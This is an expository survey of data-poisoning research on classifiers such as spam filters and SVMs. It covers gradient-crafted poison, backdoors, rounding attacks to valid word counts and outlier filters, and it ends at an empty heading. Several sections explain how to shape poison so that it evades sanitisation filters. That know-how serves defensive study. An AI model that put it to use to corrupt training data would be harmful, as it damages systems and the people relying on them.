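# Data poisoning after preprocessing, tokenisation and discrete encoding

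## Poisoning attacks and the steps data pass through before training

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. A spam filter starts out as a general formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training sets those numbers so that the formula gives the right answer on a large collection of emails that people have already marked as spam or as legitimate. Much of such a collection comes from outside the organisation that trains the model, and anyone who can send an email can add to it. A data poisoning attack makes use of that opening: the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. (In an evasion attack, by contrast, the model is already finished and the attacker disguises an input to get it past.)

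The earliest poisoning attacks come from computer security. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates them to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for network worms, and to 2008, when Blaine Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter. Nelson's group wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages as spam learned to count those words as evidence of spam and began to block mail that people wanted.

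Poisoning attacks differ in the errors the attacker wants to cause. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates the differences with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. An indiscriminate attack raises the error on ordinary inputs by shifting the boundary between the two classes, so that the classifier labels stop signs in general as speed limits. A targeted attack leaves the classifier working for nearly everybody but makes it misread one or a few stop signs that the attacker chose beforehand. A backdoor attack teaches the classifier to respond to a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses, such as a small patch in the image. The classifier then labels stop signs without the patch correctly and any stop sign with it as a speed limit. In practice, a targeted attack affects only a few specific inputs, whereas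 a backdoor affects every input that contains the trigger (Cinà, 2023, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*).

An attacker who plants a backdoor must later be able to put the trigger into an input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and test data. An indiscriminate attack doesn't need control over test data, but it is the easiest to notice because it lowers the model's accuracy.

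### Computing a harmful example

Nelson's group designed its poison by reasoning about how a spam filter works. Computing poison by following a gradient goes back to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary chosen to leave as wide a margin as possible on either side.

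Their smallest experiment has only two features, so each training example is a dot on a plane. The negative class scatters around the point (−1.5, 0) and the positive class around (1.5, 0), with 25 training dots in each. The attacker picks a positive dot, copies it, labels the copy negative and adds it to the training set. That alone shifts the boundary a little. Now the attacker asks, for each of the two coordinates, how much the classifier's error would grow if the coordinate went up by a tiny amount. The two answers together form the gradient, an arrow in the direction in which the error grows fastest. The attacker moves the dot one short step along the arrow, retrains the classifier, works out a new arrow and goes on until further steps gain almost nothing. In symbols, with $x_c$ for the poison point and $t$ for the length of the step,

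$$x_c \leftarrow x_c + t\,\frac{\nabla L(x_c)}{\lVert \nabla L(x_c)\rVert}, \qquad L(x_c)=\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\;1-y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr).$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier trained with the poison point included, and the sum runs over a separate set of examples $x_k$ with correct labels $y_k$ (+1 or −1), which the attacker keeps to measure the damage. Each term is zero when an example is well on the correct side of the boundary and grows as the example moves towards the wrong side. $L$ therefore stands in for the number of mistakes, but changes gradually rather than in whole steps.

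The difficulty is that $x_c$ affects $L$ only through training. Biggio and colleagues get around this by using a property of SVMs. As long as every training point keeps its role (outside the margin, on its edge, or in violation of it), a very small movement of the poison point produces a smooth, computable change in the boundary. They therefore move the poison point in many small steps. This procedure assumes that the attacker can change a feature by an arbitrarily small amount.

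The error surface has no upper limit when the boundary is a straight line, so Biggio and colleagues confined the poison point to a square running from −4 to 4 on each axis. The point ended up in a corner of the square, about six standard deviations from the nearer class centre. They also tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, where the classifier had to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 or 4 from 0. Adding one poison image to 100 training images raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. These are example runs on a very small training set, and the error varied considerably between repetitions, but the computed point clearly did more damage than a wrong label alone.

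Later work generalised the recipe. Cinà and colleagues write it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; L(\mathcal V,\theta^\star)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star\in\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal L(\mathcal D\cup\mathcal D_p^{\delta},\theta).$$

The right-hand part is the victim's training, which finds the parameters $\theta$ that best fit the clean data $\mathcal D$ together with the poison $\mathcal D_p^{\delta}$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses changes $\delta$ to the poison so that the resulting parameters do badly on the clean examples $\mathcal V$. The most important symbol for what follows is $\Delta$, the set of changes that the attacker may make. In the survey's example, it contains every real-valued change up to a certain size. That does not describe well what an attacker can do to an email or a row of a hospital's records.

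### From raw object to feature vector

Real training data travel along a path that looks roughly like this:

raw object → cleaning → encoding → feature vector → model

The raw object is the thing somebody made, such as an email or a program. Cleaning removes broken, repeated or suspicious items and strips parts that the model does not need. Encoding turns what remains into a list of numbers or symbols called the feature vector. The order can vary. Outlier removal, which deletes examples unlike the rest, usually comes after encoding because it needs feature vectors to measure how much examples differ. The gradient procedure works entirely on the feature vector, while an attacker who sends an email works on the raw object.

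Preprocessing can delete a crafted example. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) describes a defender who fixes a feasible set $\mathcal F$ and trains only on $(\mathcal D_c\cup\mathcal D_p)\cap\mathcal F$, the points of the clean data $\mathcal D_c$ and the poison $\mathcal D_p$ that lie inside it. A poison point outside $\mathcal F$ has no direct effect on the fitted model.

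Preprocessing may also keep a poisoned example but change it, because many different inputs can produce the same output. An encoding that counts words ignores their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give identical vectors. An attack that depends on word order no longer works after this step. But the encoding can also help an attacker, who may choose the most innocent-looking email among all those that produce the same harmful vector.

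Finally, preprocessing restricts the values that an example can take, so some vectors do not correspond to any object. A word count is a whole number, a yes/no feature has two possible values, and a pixel in an ordinary image file is a whole number from 0 to 255.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe the last two effects together by treating the encoding as a function $\varphi$ from objects to vectors of real numbers. Usually, different objects can map to the same vector and some vectors match no object, so an attacker who has found a good vector cannot simply run $\varphi$ backwards. The paper is about evasion, mostly of Android malware detectors, but the same obstacle applies when the object is a training example.

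### Four questions about feasibility

Whether an attack is feasible then comes down to four questions.

1. Is there a valid feature vector near the crafted one?
2. Can anybody make a real object that has this vector?
3. Does the object survive cleaning?
4. Does the model still learn the intended effect from what is left?

Restricting values raises the first two, and deletion raises the third. Merging different inputs mostly affects the fourth, because a poisoned example can stay in the dataset but lose the part that did the harm.

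A hypothetical spam filter records how often each of several thousand words occurs in a message, and the message's total length in words. As in the 2008 attack, the attacker wants legitimate mail to go to the spam folder, and computes one vector to add to the training set as spam.

The optimiser returns a vector in which 1,000 common words each occur 0.4 times. Rounding each count to the nearest whole number gives 0, so the nearest valid vector describes a blank email and the attack is lost entirely. The distance between the two vectors is $\sqrt{1000\times 0.4^2}\approx 12.6$, which is the full length of the crafted vector.

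Even if an attacker restricts every feature to whole numbers, the resulting vector may not correspond to any possible email. For example, it could have 300 different words occurring once each and a total length of 40 words. Each value is allowed on its own, but a 40-word email cannot contain 300 different words. Features often depend on each other in this way. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who posts tweets to change word frequencies and, in doing so, also changes every feature based on the number of tweets.

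With the length corrected to 300, the attacker has a real email and sends it. The email is just a list of words, though, and the operator's cleaning step removes messages that differ too much from other mail.

So the attacker writes proper prose around the words and, to keep the visible message short, puts most of them into what looks like a quoted earlier message. This email passes, but the cleaning step also strips quoted text before the words are counted, so only a short, unremarkable note reaches the model. The poisoned email is still in the training set, but the retrained filter blocks no more legitimate mail than before.

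An attacker can overcome some of these difficulties by making extra poison. Suciu and colleagues expect some poison to disappear before training and an attack to fail if too little is left, so their targeted attack, StingRay, makes more examples than it needs. An attacker can also start with the object itself instead of a feature vector. Nelson's group composed actual emails, so they didn't have to make sure a vector was valid or find an object to match it. An attacker who works this way has to do without a gradient or obtain one indirectly.

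Pierazzi and colleagues list four considerations for evasion: which changes the attacker can make, whether the object still does its job, whether it looks plausible to a person, and whether it withstands preprocessing. Their list covers much of the same ground as the questions about the object and its survival. It has no counterpart to the last question because the model in an evasion attack is fixed, and the attacker need only find out how it classifies the finished object. In a poisoning attack, the model does not yet exist, and its response will depend on all the other data that survive alongside the poison.

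### What the attacker knows and controls

Published attacks usually assume that the attacker knows a great deal. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the way it learns. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) assumes the attacker also knows the test set, though it does not claim that this is typical. A defence that works only against an uninformed attacker is a poor one, and Steinhardt and colleagues add that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details of a system. They are stricter about control, letting the attacker add examples but not modify existing ones, because adding can be as easy as opening a user account, while modifying requires breaking in.

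Weaker attackers collect similar data, train a surrogate model of their own, compute the poison against it and hope that the poison also works on the real model. NIST classes these as grey-box attacks, where the attacker's knowledge lies between full and almost none, and notes that such attackers are commonly assumed to know the feature representation. It names cybersecurity, finance and healthcare as fields where this assumption matters, because a separate step extracts the features before training.

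Suciu and colleagues' FAIL model describes an attacker by the features they can read, the learning algorithm they know, the training instances they have, and the features they can change, which the model calls leverage. The features an attacker can read often differ from those they can change. A programmer decides which system calls a program makes, but may be unable to read or change the reputation score that a security company assigns to it.

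Attackers also may not control the labels. The 2012 gradient procedure assumes the attacker can choose the label of each poisoned example. Biggio and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a spammer can send any message but cannot make recipients label it as the attack requires. When other people or an antivirus service assign the labels, the attacker must use correctly labelled examples, which is called clean-label poisoning.

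There are good reasons to assume that an attacker is well informed, but they apply only to what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows every line of a spam filter's code still cannot send an email in which a word occurs 0.4 times.

### What an experiment on feature vectors measures

The simplest way to test a poisoning attack is to load a dataset that is already encoded, append the crafted vectors as extra rows, train the model and measure the error. This adds the poison after every step that could have stopped it. A high error therefore shows that the model would perform badly if these vectors were in its training data. The test answers the question about learning, but not the other three.

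How much preprocessing matters to a poisoning attack depends on the data. For handwritten digits the features are the pixels, so, as Biggio and colleagues noted, the image maps directly to the model's input. For spam they expected a more complicated mapping, with normalisation and steps that have no gradient, and they left the problem of inverting it (the inverse feature-mapping problem) to future work. Much of the later research also used images. NIST observes that the main clean-label targeted attacks, except StingRay, have been tested only on continuous image data. Gradients are easiest to use on such data, so the attacks' success there is weak evidence about how they would perform on tables, programs or text.

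Attack results change when experiments include some of the missing steps. Koh and colleagues required whole-number word counts and let the defender run one of five automatic outlier detectors before training. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past the detectors. Attacks they designed to evade the detectors did, and raised a spam classifier's error on the Enron email collection from 3% to 24%, with poison equal to 3% of the clean examples. The experiment therefore covers valid values and one kind of cleaning as well as learning. If the features are only word counts, the attacker can also write a matching message by listing the words in any order. But the detectors examined vectors rather than messages, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a poison point could satisfy all their constraints and still look odd to a human expert.

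## Rounding a real-valued attack to word counts and yes/no features

Many text classifiers take word counts as input. A bag-of-words encoding fixes a vocabulary in advance and records how often each word in it occurs in a document. A coarser version records only 1 if a word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. An email of a few hundred words becomes a list of several thousand numbers, nearly all of them 0.

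A gradient procedure can easily end with 0.1 for the word "meeting". No document matches that value, because the entry is 0 if the author leaves the word out and at least 1 otherwise. (An encoding that divided each count by the length of the document would allow 0.1, but then the shares could not add up to more than 1.)

### Relaxation and two kinds of rounding

Searching only among valid vectors is hard because 500 yes/no features already allow $2^{500}$ of them, and gradient methods can't take small steps from one to another. Attackers therefore commonly use relaxation, in which they solve the problem as if every feature could take any real value, then round the answer to whole numbers.

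Nearest rounding replaces each value with the closest whole number. Randomised rounding goes up or down by chance, with the odds set by the fractional part:

$$\hat x_i=\begin{cases}\lfloor x_i\rfloor+1 & \text{with probability } x_i-\lfloor x_i\rfloor,\\ \lfloor x_i\rfloor & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lfloor x_i\rfloor$ is $x_i$ rounded down. A value of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, so the average is still 2.3. A value of 0.1 becomes 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

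Suppose an attack computes a vector with 500 words at 0.1 each. A linear model scores a document by adding up its entries, each multiplied by a weight, so if these words all have weight $w$, the vector scores $50w$. Nearest rounding sets every entry to 0, as in the earlier spam example, and the score falls to 0. Randomised rounding produces a document with about 50 of the words (the standard deviation is $\sqrt{500\times0.1\times0.9}\approx6.7$), and the average score is still $50w$. Randomised rounding also preserves the average score when the weights differ, because the average of a weighted sum depends only on the average of each entry.

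Rounding also roughly preserves the attack's average effect on training. A linear SVM adjusts its weights in response to examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and each such example shifts the weights in proportion to its feature vector. On average, a batch of rounded documents therefore shifts the weights in the same direction and by the same amount as copies of the fractional vector would, provided that the rounded documents are still on the wrong side or too close. The attacker needs a batch because a single rounded document shifts the weights of some 50 words at full strength and leaves the other 450 unchanged, while among 100 such documents each word appears in about 10, give or take 3.

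Randomised rounding preserves the attack even though it typically shifts the computed vector by about 6.7, while nearest rounding shifts it by only $\sqrt{500\times0.1^2}\approx2.2$, the smallest shift that reaches a valid vector. The errors from nearest rounding all point the same way and add up, whereas random errors largely cancel. An attack can therefore fail even when the rounded vector is close to the computed one.

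### An upper bound on the damage

Rounding gives the attacker a valid attack, but it doesn't show how much more damage the best valid attack would do. Steinhardt and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the damage any attack could do.

Data poisoning can be modelled as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned examples to the defender's $n$ clean ones, and the defender trains only on the examples inside the feasible set $\mathcal F$. The attacker tries to maximise the trained model's loss on new data.

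That worst case is too hard to compute, so Steinhardt and colleagues replace it with something easier. They assume that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and that the filter removes too little clean data to matter. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poison can only make the total larger. What is left is a game over a single quantity, the total training loss, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower:

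$$\max_{\mathcal D_p\subseteq\mathcal F}\;\min_{\theta}\;\tfrac1n L(\theta;\mathcal D_c\cup\mathcal D_p)\;\le\;\min_\theta U(\theta),$$

$$U(\theta)=\epsilon\,\max_{z\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;z)\;+\;\tfrac1n L(\theta;\mathcal D_c).$$

On the left, the attacker chooses the poison $\mathcal D_p$ and the defender then fits the parameters $\theta$ to it. On the right, the defender chooses $\theta$ first. Moving second helps the attacker, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the left. It also simplifies the attacker's problem, because the best attack against a fixed model is to add $\epsilon n$ copies of the permitted example $z$ (features and label together) with the highest loss $\ell$.

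None of this requires $\mathcal F$ to be continuous. The defender minimises $U$ over the model's parameters $\theta$, which vary continuously even when the features are word counts. For any one poisoned example, the loss is a convex function of $\theta$, and the maximum of these losses is also convex, however many examples are permitted. Any local minimum of $U$ is therefore a global minimum. If the search stops early, the value it has reached is still a valid upper bound, because every $\theta$ gives one.

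Requiring whole-number word counts makes $U$ harder to compute, because computing it involves finding the permitted example with the highest loss. Allowing fractional counts makes this search easier, and the result doesn't need to be rounded. The relaxation enlarges $\mathcal F$, so the maximum loss cannot decrease. The bound may become too pessimistic, but it still gives the defender a valid guarantee, even if the worst example could not be a real email.

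The same calculation produces an attack. The algorithm finds the worst permitted example for the current model, adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss on the clean data and that example together, and repeats this $\epsilon n$ times. The examples it collects are the attack, and training on them gives a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the lower and upper limits approach each other on large datasets, provided the algorithm finds the worst example at every step.

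Computing the guarantee requires the clean data, which a defender under attack has only mixed with poisoned data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks.

### Whole-number attacks on emails and film reviews

Their experiments give the defender an oracle: the defence knows the true centre $\mu_y$ of each class $y$, which no real defender does. It discards an example that is too far from the centre of its class in a straight line (the sphere test) or too far along the line that joins the two centres (the slab test). For an SVM, the worst permitted example with label $y$ then solves

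$$\min_x\; y\,\theta^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-\mu_y\rVert\le r_y\quad\text{and}\quad |v^{\top}(x-\mu_y)|\le s_y,$$

where $r_y$ and $s_y$ are the limits of the two tests and $v$ is the vector from one class centre to the other. With real-valued features this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. For text, Steinhardt and colleagues add the requirement that every entry of $x$ be a whole number of at least 0. That makes it an integer quadratic program, which can be very expensive to solve.

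They tried it on two datasets. The Enron spam data have 4,137 training emails and 5,166 distinct words, and an SVM trained on clean data classifies 97% of new emails correctly. For Enron, the commercial solver Gurobi found whole-number examples that were approximately the worst possible. The IMDB data have 25,000 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 89,527 distinct words, with 88% accuracy on clean data. The IMDB problem was too large for Gurobi to solve even approximately, so they solved the relaxed problem and applied randomised rounding.

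On both collections, the upper bound without the whole-number requirement was well above the loss that the valid attacks achieved. The relaxed bound allows for fractional emails, which nobody can send, but the solver and the rounding may also have missed valid emails that would have raised the loss further. The gap is therefore an upper limit on how much the whole-number requirement reduced the training loss the attacker could cause, and the actual reduction may be much smaller.

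The valid attacks still raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23% by adding 750 poisoned reviews, equal to 3% of the clean ones, even though these reviews had to get past the oracle. Copying existing reviews with the opposite label did not work.

The paper introduces the text features as yes/no indicators of whether a word is present, but the constraint in its program allows any whole number from 0 upwards, which fits word counts. The constraint would therefore allow an attack that uses a word five times and gives its feature the value 5, which is invalid for a yes/no feature.

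### Do whole numbers protect a classifier?

Discrete data can be more vulnerable than real-valued data, even though the attacker has fewer vectors to choose from. In the same paper, attacks did less damage to two image datasets than to the reviews, although the image experiments ignored the restrictions on pixel values and let every feature take any real value. On MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified limit for any attack, subject to the approximations above, was 7%. On Dogfish, which contains photographs of dogs and fish, the corresponding figures were 4% and 10%.

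Part of this resilience comes from the oracle. When the defender estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift those estimates, and at 30% poison the error reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. Both datasets were still safe at 5% poison or less.

Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that IMDB is vulnerable because it has so many features that are irrelevant to the classification. The irrelevant features enlarge the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart. The sphere test may allow this because the sphere has to be large enough to keep most genuine reviews, which lie far from the average review because each uses its own small selection from nearly 90,000 words. The slab test ignores any word that is equally common in both classes, since such a word contributes nothing to the line between the centres. An attacker can therefore fill negative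 reviews with words like "scene" until the model treats those words as signs of a negative review, which lowers the scores of positive reviews that contain them.

This was an explanation after the fact, based on how the data looked. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later gave it stronger support in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, which tested four leading attacks on undefended linear models. They took new measurements partly because they believed some earlier evaluations, including those of Steinhardt and colleagues and of Koh and colleagues, had generated invalid poisoning points. With 3% poison, the strongest attack on an SVM raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, by about 9 on Dogfish and by more than 30 on Enron. So the digits resist small amounts of poison even without an oracle, while the emails are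 easy to attack.

Suya and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the examples are distributed once a linear model has reduced each one to a single number. A dataset is hard to poison if the two classes are far apart on that scale, each class is tightly bunched, and the permitted poison covers only a short range. They prove this for idealised bell-shaped data and derive limits for more general data. The clean error rate is, by comparison, a poor guide to how easily a dataset can be poisoned. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary made the task easier, but the attack still raised the error by more than 30 percentage points.

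On this account, yes/no features by themselves should give no protection. If every feature in a linear model can vary between 0 and 1, the score is highest when each feature with a positive weight is 1 and each feature with a negative weight is 0. That is already a valid yes/no vector, so forbidding fractions does not narrow the range of scores.

Fractions become useful to the attacker once a filter limits distance. Suppose the filter allows only vectors within a certain distance of the blank email, and 500 words each have weight 1. The best real-valued attack spreads evenly over all 500 words, which produces values like 0.1. A valid email must stay within the same distance using only whole-number word counts.

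| Distance allowed | Best real-valued vector | Score | Best valid email | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ | 500 words at 0.1 | 50 | 5 words | 5 |
| $\sqrt{50}\approx7.1$ | 500 words at 0.32 | 158 | 50 words | 50 |
| $\sqrt{500}\approx22.4$ | 500 words at 1 | 500 | 500 words | 500 |

(Repeating a word does not help. Two occurrences of one word use up as much of the squared distance as single occurrences of four different words.)

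The whole-number requirement removes nine-tenths of the attack's effect when the filter is tight and none of it when the filter is loose. These figures are only illustrative, because real filters measure distance from the average email of a class and real weights are unequal. But they suggest how the IMDB experiment could show both a very damaging attack and a wide gap between the attack and the bound. A large vocabulary lets a fractional attack spread over more words, which raises the relaxed bound. Ordinary reviews are also far apart, so the filter has to be loose enough to allow plenty of whole words.

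Whole numbers can therefore weaken an attack, but only together with a filter that keeps the poison close to ordinary data, and for text such a filter is hard to set without losing genuine documents. (Randomised rounding has a related weakness, since it tends to push points outwards, where a filter may catch them.)

### When the whole numbers count records

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) gives a formula for how much an attack loses through rounding, although the rounded values are numbers of copies of each record rather than word counts. The attacker deletes or duplicates records in somebody else's dataset. Each record $X_i$ has a weight $w_i$, where 0 deletes it, 1 keeps it and a larger number $k$ means $k$ copies. The contents of the records never change, so every vector in the poisoned dataset still matches a real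 object. However, the attacker must be able to remove other people's data.

The victim in this case uses Bayesian inference, which yields a probability distribution over the parameters, called the posterior, in place of a single best setting. With weights, the posterior is

$$\pi_w(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_i p(X_i\mid\theta)^{w_i},$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ describes what the victim believed before seeing the data and $p(X_i\mid\theta)$ is the probability of a record under the parameters $\theta$. The formula works perfectly well with $w_i=0.4$, but no dataset contains four-tenths of a record. So the attacker relaxes the weights, moves them in small steps until the posterior is as close as possible to a chosen target, and rounds at the end. A budget $B$ limits the total number of deletions and extra copies.

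Naveiro and colleagues write $F(w)$ for the squared distance between the posterior and the target, which the attacker wants to make small. If $w_T$ is the relaxed solution and $d$ is the change that rounding makes to it, then

$$F(w_T+d)-F(w_T)\;\le\; d\cdot\nabla F(w_T)+\tfrac12\,\xi\,\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the slope of $F$ at the relaxed solution, multiplied by the change that rounding makes. The second depends on the length of that change and on $\xi$, the greatest curvature of $F$ in the permitted region. If the relaxed weights are close to whole numbers, both terms are small and rounding weakens the attack only slightly.

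Because $\xi$ is usually unknown, the bound explains the loss from rounding better than it predicts it. The bound also compares the rounded attack with the relaxed point that the search reached, and Naveiro and colleagues acknowledge that the best whole-number attack may be elsewhere.

Their proofs don't cover word counts, but the inequality holds for any smooth function and helps explain the 500-word example. Nearest rounding moves the vector a squared distance of only 5, but directly against the slope, and the first term contains the whole loss. Randomised rounding makes the first term zero on average but raises the squared distance to about 45. A linear score has no curvature, so the second term disappears and randomised rounding causes no loss on average. The more curved the attacker's objective is, the greater the loss the extra distance can cause.

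Naveiro and colleagues use nearest rounding, adjusted to stay within the budget. This can fail here as it does with words. If the relaxed solution lowers the weight of 100 records from 1 to 0.8, the total change is equivalent to 20 deletions, but every weight rounds back to 1 and the dataset does not change.

The alternative to rounding is to make only whole-number changes from the start. Naveiro and colleagues test two greedy methods that do this. The simpler one computes the gradient once, on the clean data, and changes the $B$ records that appear to matter most. The other changes one record at a time and recomputes the gradient after each change.

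In a simulated regression with 200 records, the attacker tried to move the estimate of one coefficient from about 2 to 0. The step-by-step greedy method did about as well as relaxation with rounding, although its results varied more at large budgets. The one-shot method soon stopped improving because its ranking of the records went out of date as the posterior changed.

Rounding did better on real data, a survey of 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. Frequently flooded sites tended to contain more zinc, and the attacker wanted to erase that association by deleting samples only. Relaxation with rounding came close after 20 deletions. In one of the best runs, the estimated effect fell from 0.42 to 0.05, and the range of plausible values, which had been entirely above zero, now included zero. The step-by-step method needed 30 deletions to come as close, and the one-shot method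 still had not done so after 40. The gradients were noisier here because the posterior had no exact formula and had to be simulated. Relaxation may have had the advantage because its many small steps can average out the noise, whereas a greedy step selects a whole record based on one noisy estimate. However, five runs per method on a single dataset are thin evidence for a general rule.

Rounding also caused errors in the other direction. At larger budgets on the Meuse data, it sometimes pushed the estimate past 0. In one version of the simulation, the relaxed solution hit the target exactly, but the final rounding overshot it. Overshooting is a failure for an attacker who wants a particular value, but not for one who only wants to cause as many errors as possible.

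Missing the target estimate matters less when the victim uses the estimate to make a yes/no decision. Naveiro and colleagues used a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes to model a regulator who requires protective work on a new home if the expected health cost exceeds the work's cost of 2,000. With the clean data, the expected health cost was about 2,188. The attacker used relaxation and rounding to aim for 1,950. Deleting seven homes, none in the new home's county, lowered the estimate only to 1,976, but that was still below 2,000 and reversed the decision.

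## Outlier removal and the extra distance that rounding adds

Randomised rounding preserves an attack's average effect on training, but it moves each poisoned example away from the vector that the attacker computed. If the defender removes outliers before training, this extra distance can cause the poisoned examples to be removed. Koh and colleagues designed attacks on word counts that account for both rounding and outlier removal, and tested them against five outlier filters.

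### The five filters

Each filter scores every training example by how unusual it is. The defender computes the scores from the whole training set, including the poison, then deletes the highest-scoring 5% of each class and trains on the rest.

| Filter | Score of an example $x$ with label $y$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ | Distance from the centre of its class |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_+-\mu_-)^{\top}(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ | Distance from that centre along the line between the two class centres |
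| Loss | $\ell(\theta_0;x,y)$ | How badly a model $\theta_0$, trained on the unfiltered data, fits the example |
| Low-rank | $\lVert(I-VV^{\top})x\rVert$ | The part of the example that the main patterns $V$ in the data cannot reproduce |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest example | How isolated the example is |

The distance and slab filters are the previous section's sphere and slab tests without the oracle, so each centre $\mu_y$ is now an average that includes the poison. In a linear model, the loss filter resembles the slab filter, except that training determines the direction onto which points are projected.

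The low-rank filter relies on words occurring in groups. Emails about meetings, for example, tend to share the same few dozen words. The filter uses a singular value decomposition to find the most important of these patterns, rebuilds each email from them, and measures how far the result is from the original. Koh and colleagues kept just enough patterns to account for 95% of the data's total squared size.

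They ran the filters one at a time against the same poison and judged each attack by the filter that limited it most. The poison was at most 3% of the size of the clean data, or about 124 emails added to Enron's 4,137.

The filter deletes 5% of each class separately, so it can leave poison behind even when only 3% of the data is poisoned. Only about 30% of the Enron emails are spam, but one of the attacks labels about 70% of its poison as spam. The spam class then contains about 87 poisoned emails and 1,241 genuine ones, and the filter removes only 66 emails from it. Even if every poisoned email were ranked first for removal, about 20 would remain in the training set.

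### How rounding exposes the poison

Suppose one entry of the computed vector is $x$, with whole part $m=\lfloor x\rfloor$ and fractional part $p=x-m$, which is also the probability of rounding up. The average of the squared result is

$$\mathbb E[\hat x^2]=(1-p)\,m^2+p\,(m+1)^2=m^2+p\,(2m+1).$$

Replacing $p$ by $x-m$ gives the formula in the paper:

$$f(x)=x\bigl(\lceil x\rceil+\lfloor x\rfloor\bigr)-\lceil x\rceil\lfloor x\rfloor,$$

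where $\lceil x\rceil$ is $x$ rounded up. For a whole number, $f(x)$ is simply $x^2$, because there is nothing to round. Between 0 and 1 it equals $x$, which is larger than $x^2$. An entry of 0.1 therefore contributes 0.01 to the squared length before rounding and 0.1 on average afterwards. For a vector with 500 entries of 0.1, the squared length rises from 5 to an expected 50, and the length itself from about 2.2 to about 7.1.

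The distance filter measures from the class centre instead of from the blank email, but rounding adds the same amount:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat x-\mu_y\rVert^2=\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert^2+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

Each fractional entry adds at most 0.25, but the total becomes large because an attack on text can use hundreds or thousands of words. In the example, the total is $500\times0.1\times0.9=45$.

Attackers have little room for this extra distance, because poison is often most damaging at the filter's limit. When Steinhardt and colleagues attacked the handwritten digits, most of their poison ended up close to a single point on the edge of the permitted region. If rounding moves a point on the edge further out, the filter deletes it.

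Rounding also moves poisoned examples apart. If the attacker independently rounds two identical copies of the 500-word vector, the expected squared distance between them rises from zero to 90, or a distance of about 9.5, so the nearest-neighbour filter scores each copy as more isolated.

The loss filter can catch rounded poison as well. Rounding turns an entry of 0.01 into 1 in about one email in a hundred. If the model gives the corresponding word a large weight, that email may have a much higher loss than the vector it was rounded from.

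### Allowing for the distance in advance

Steinhardt and colleagues dealt with the extra distance by keeping their fractional vectors well inside the filter's limit. This leaves room for rounding, but it also rules out some of the most damaging vectors. Koh and colleagues instead limited the distance that the vector would have after rounding. If $\tau_y$ is the greatest distance that the filter allows, their constraint is

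$$\sum_i f(x_i)-2\,\mu_y^{\top}x+\lVert\mu_y\rVert^2\;\le\;\tau_y^2.$$

The left-hand side is the expected squared distance from the centre. The formula for $f$ looks awkward to optimise, but its graph consists of straight lines joining the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on. Extended in both directions, each of these lines stays on or below the graph, so $f$ is the largest of them at every point:

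$$f(x)=\max_{k=0,1,2,\dots}\bigl[(2k+1)x-k(k+1)\bigr].$$

Keeping the maximum of several lines below a value means keeping every line below it, so the constraint becomes a list of linear inequalities, which standard software can handle. Koh and colleagues ended each word's list at the word's highest count in any document in the dataset.

The new constraint removes the advantage of spreading an attack thinly over many words. In the previous section's example, with a limit of $\sqrt{50}$, using 500 words at 0.32 more than tripled the best score that a valid email could reach. After rounding, that fractional vector would have an expected squared length of 158, more than three times the squared limit of 50. Under the new constraint the highest possible score is 50, which an attack can reach with either 50 whole words or 500 words at 0.1.

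If some words have larger weights than others, the attacker does best to use whole occurrences of the most useful ones. This probably explains Koh and colleagues' observation that the linear constraints tend to give solutions that are nearly whole numbers, which change little when rounded.

The constraint applies only to the average, so some rounded emails can still end up outside the filter's limit.

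### Clustering the poison

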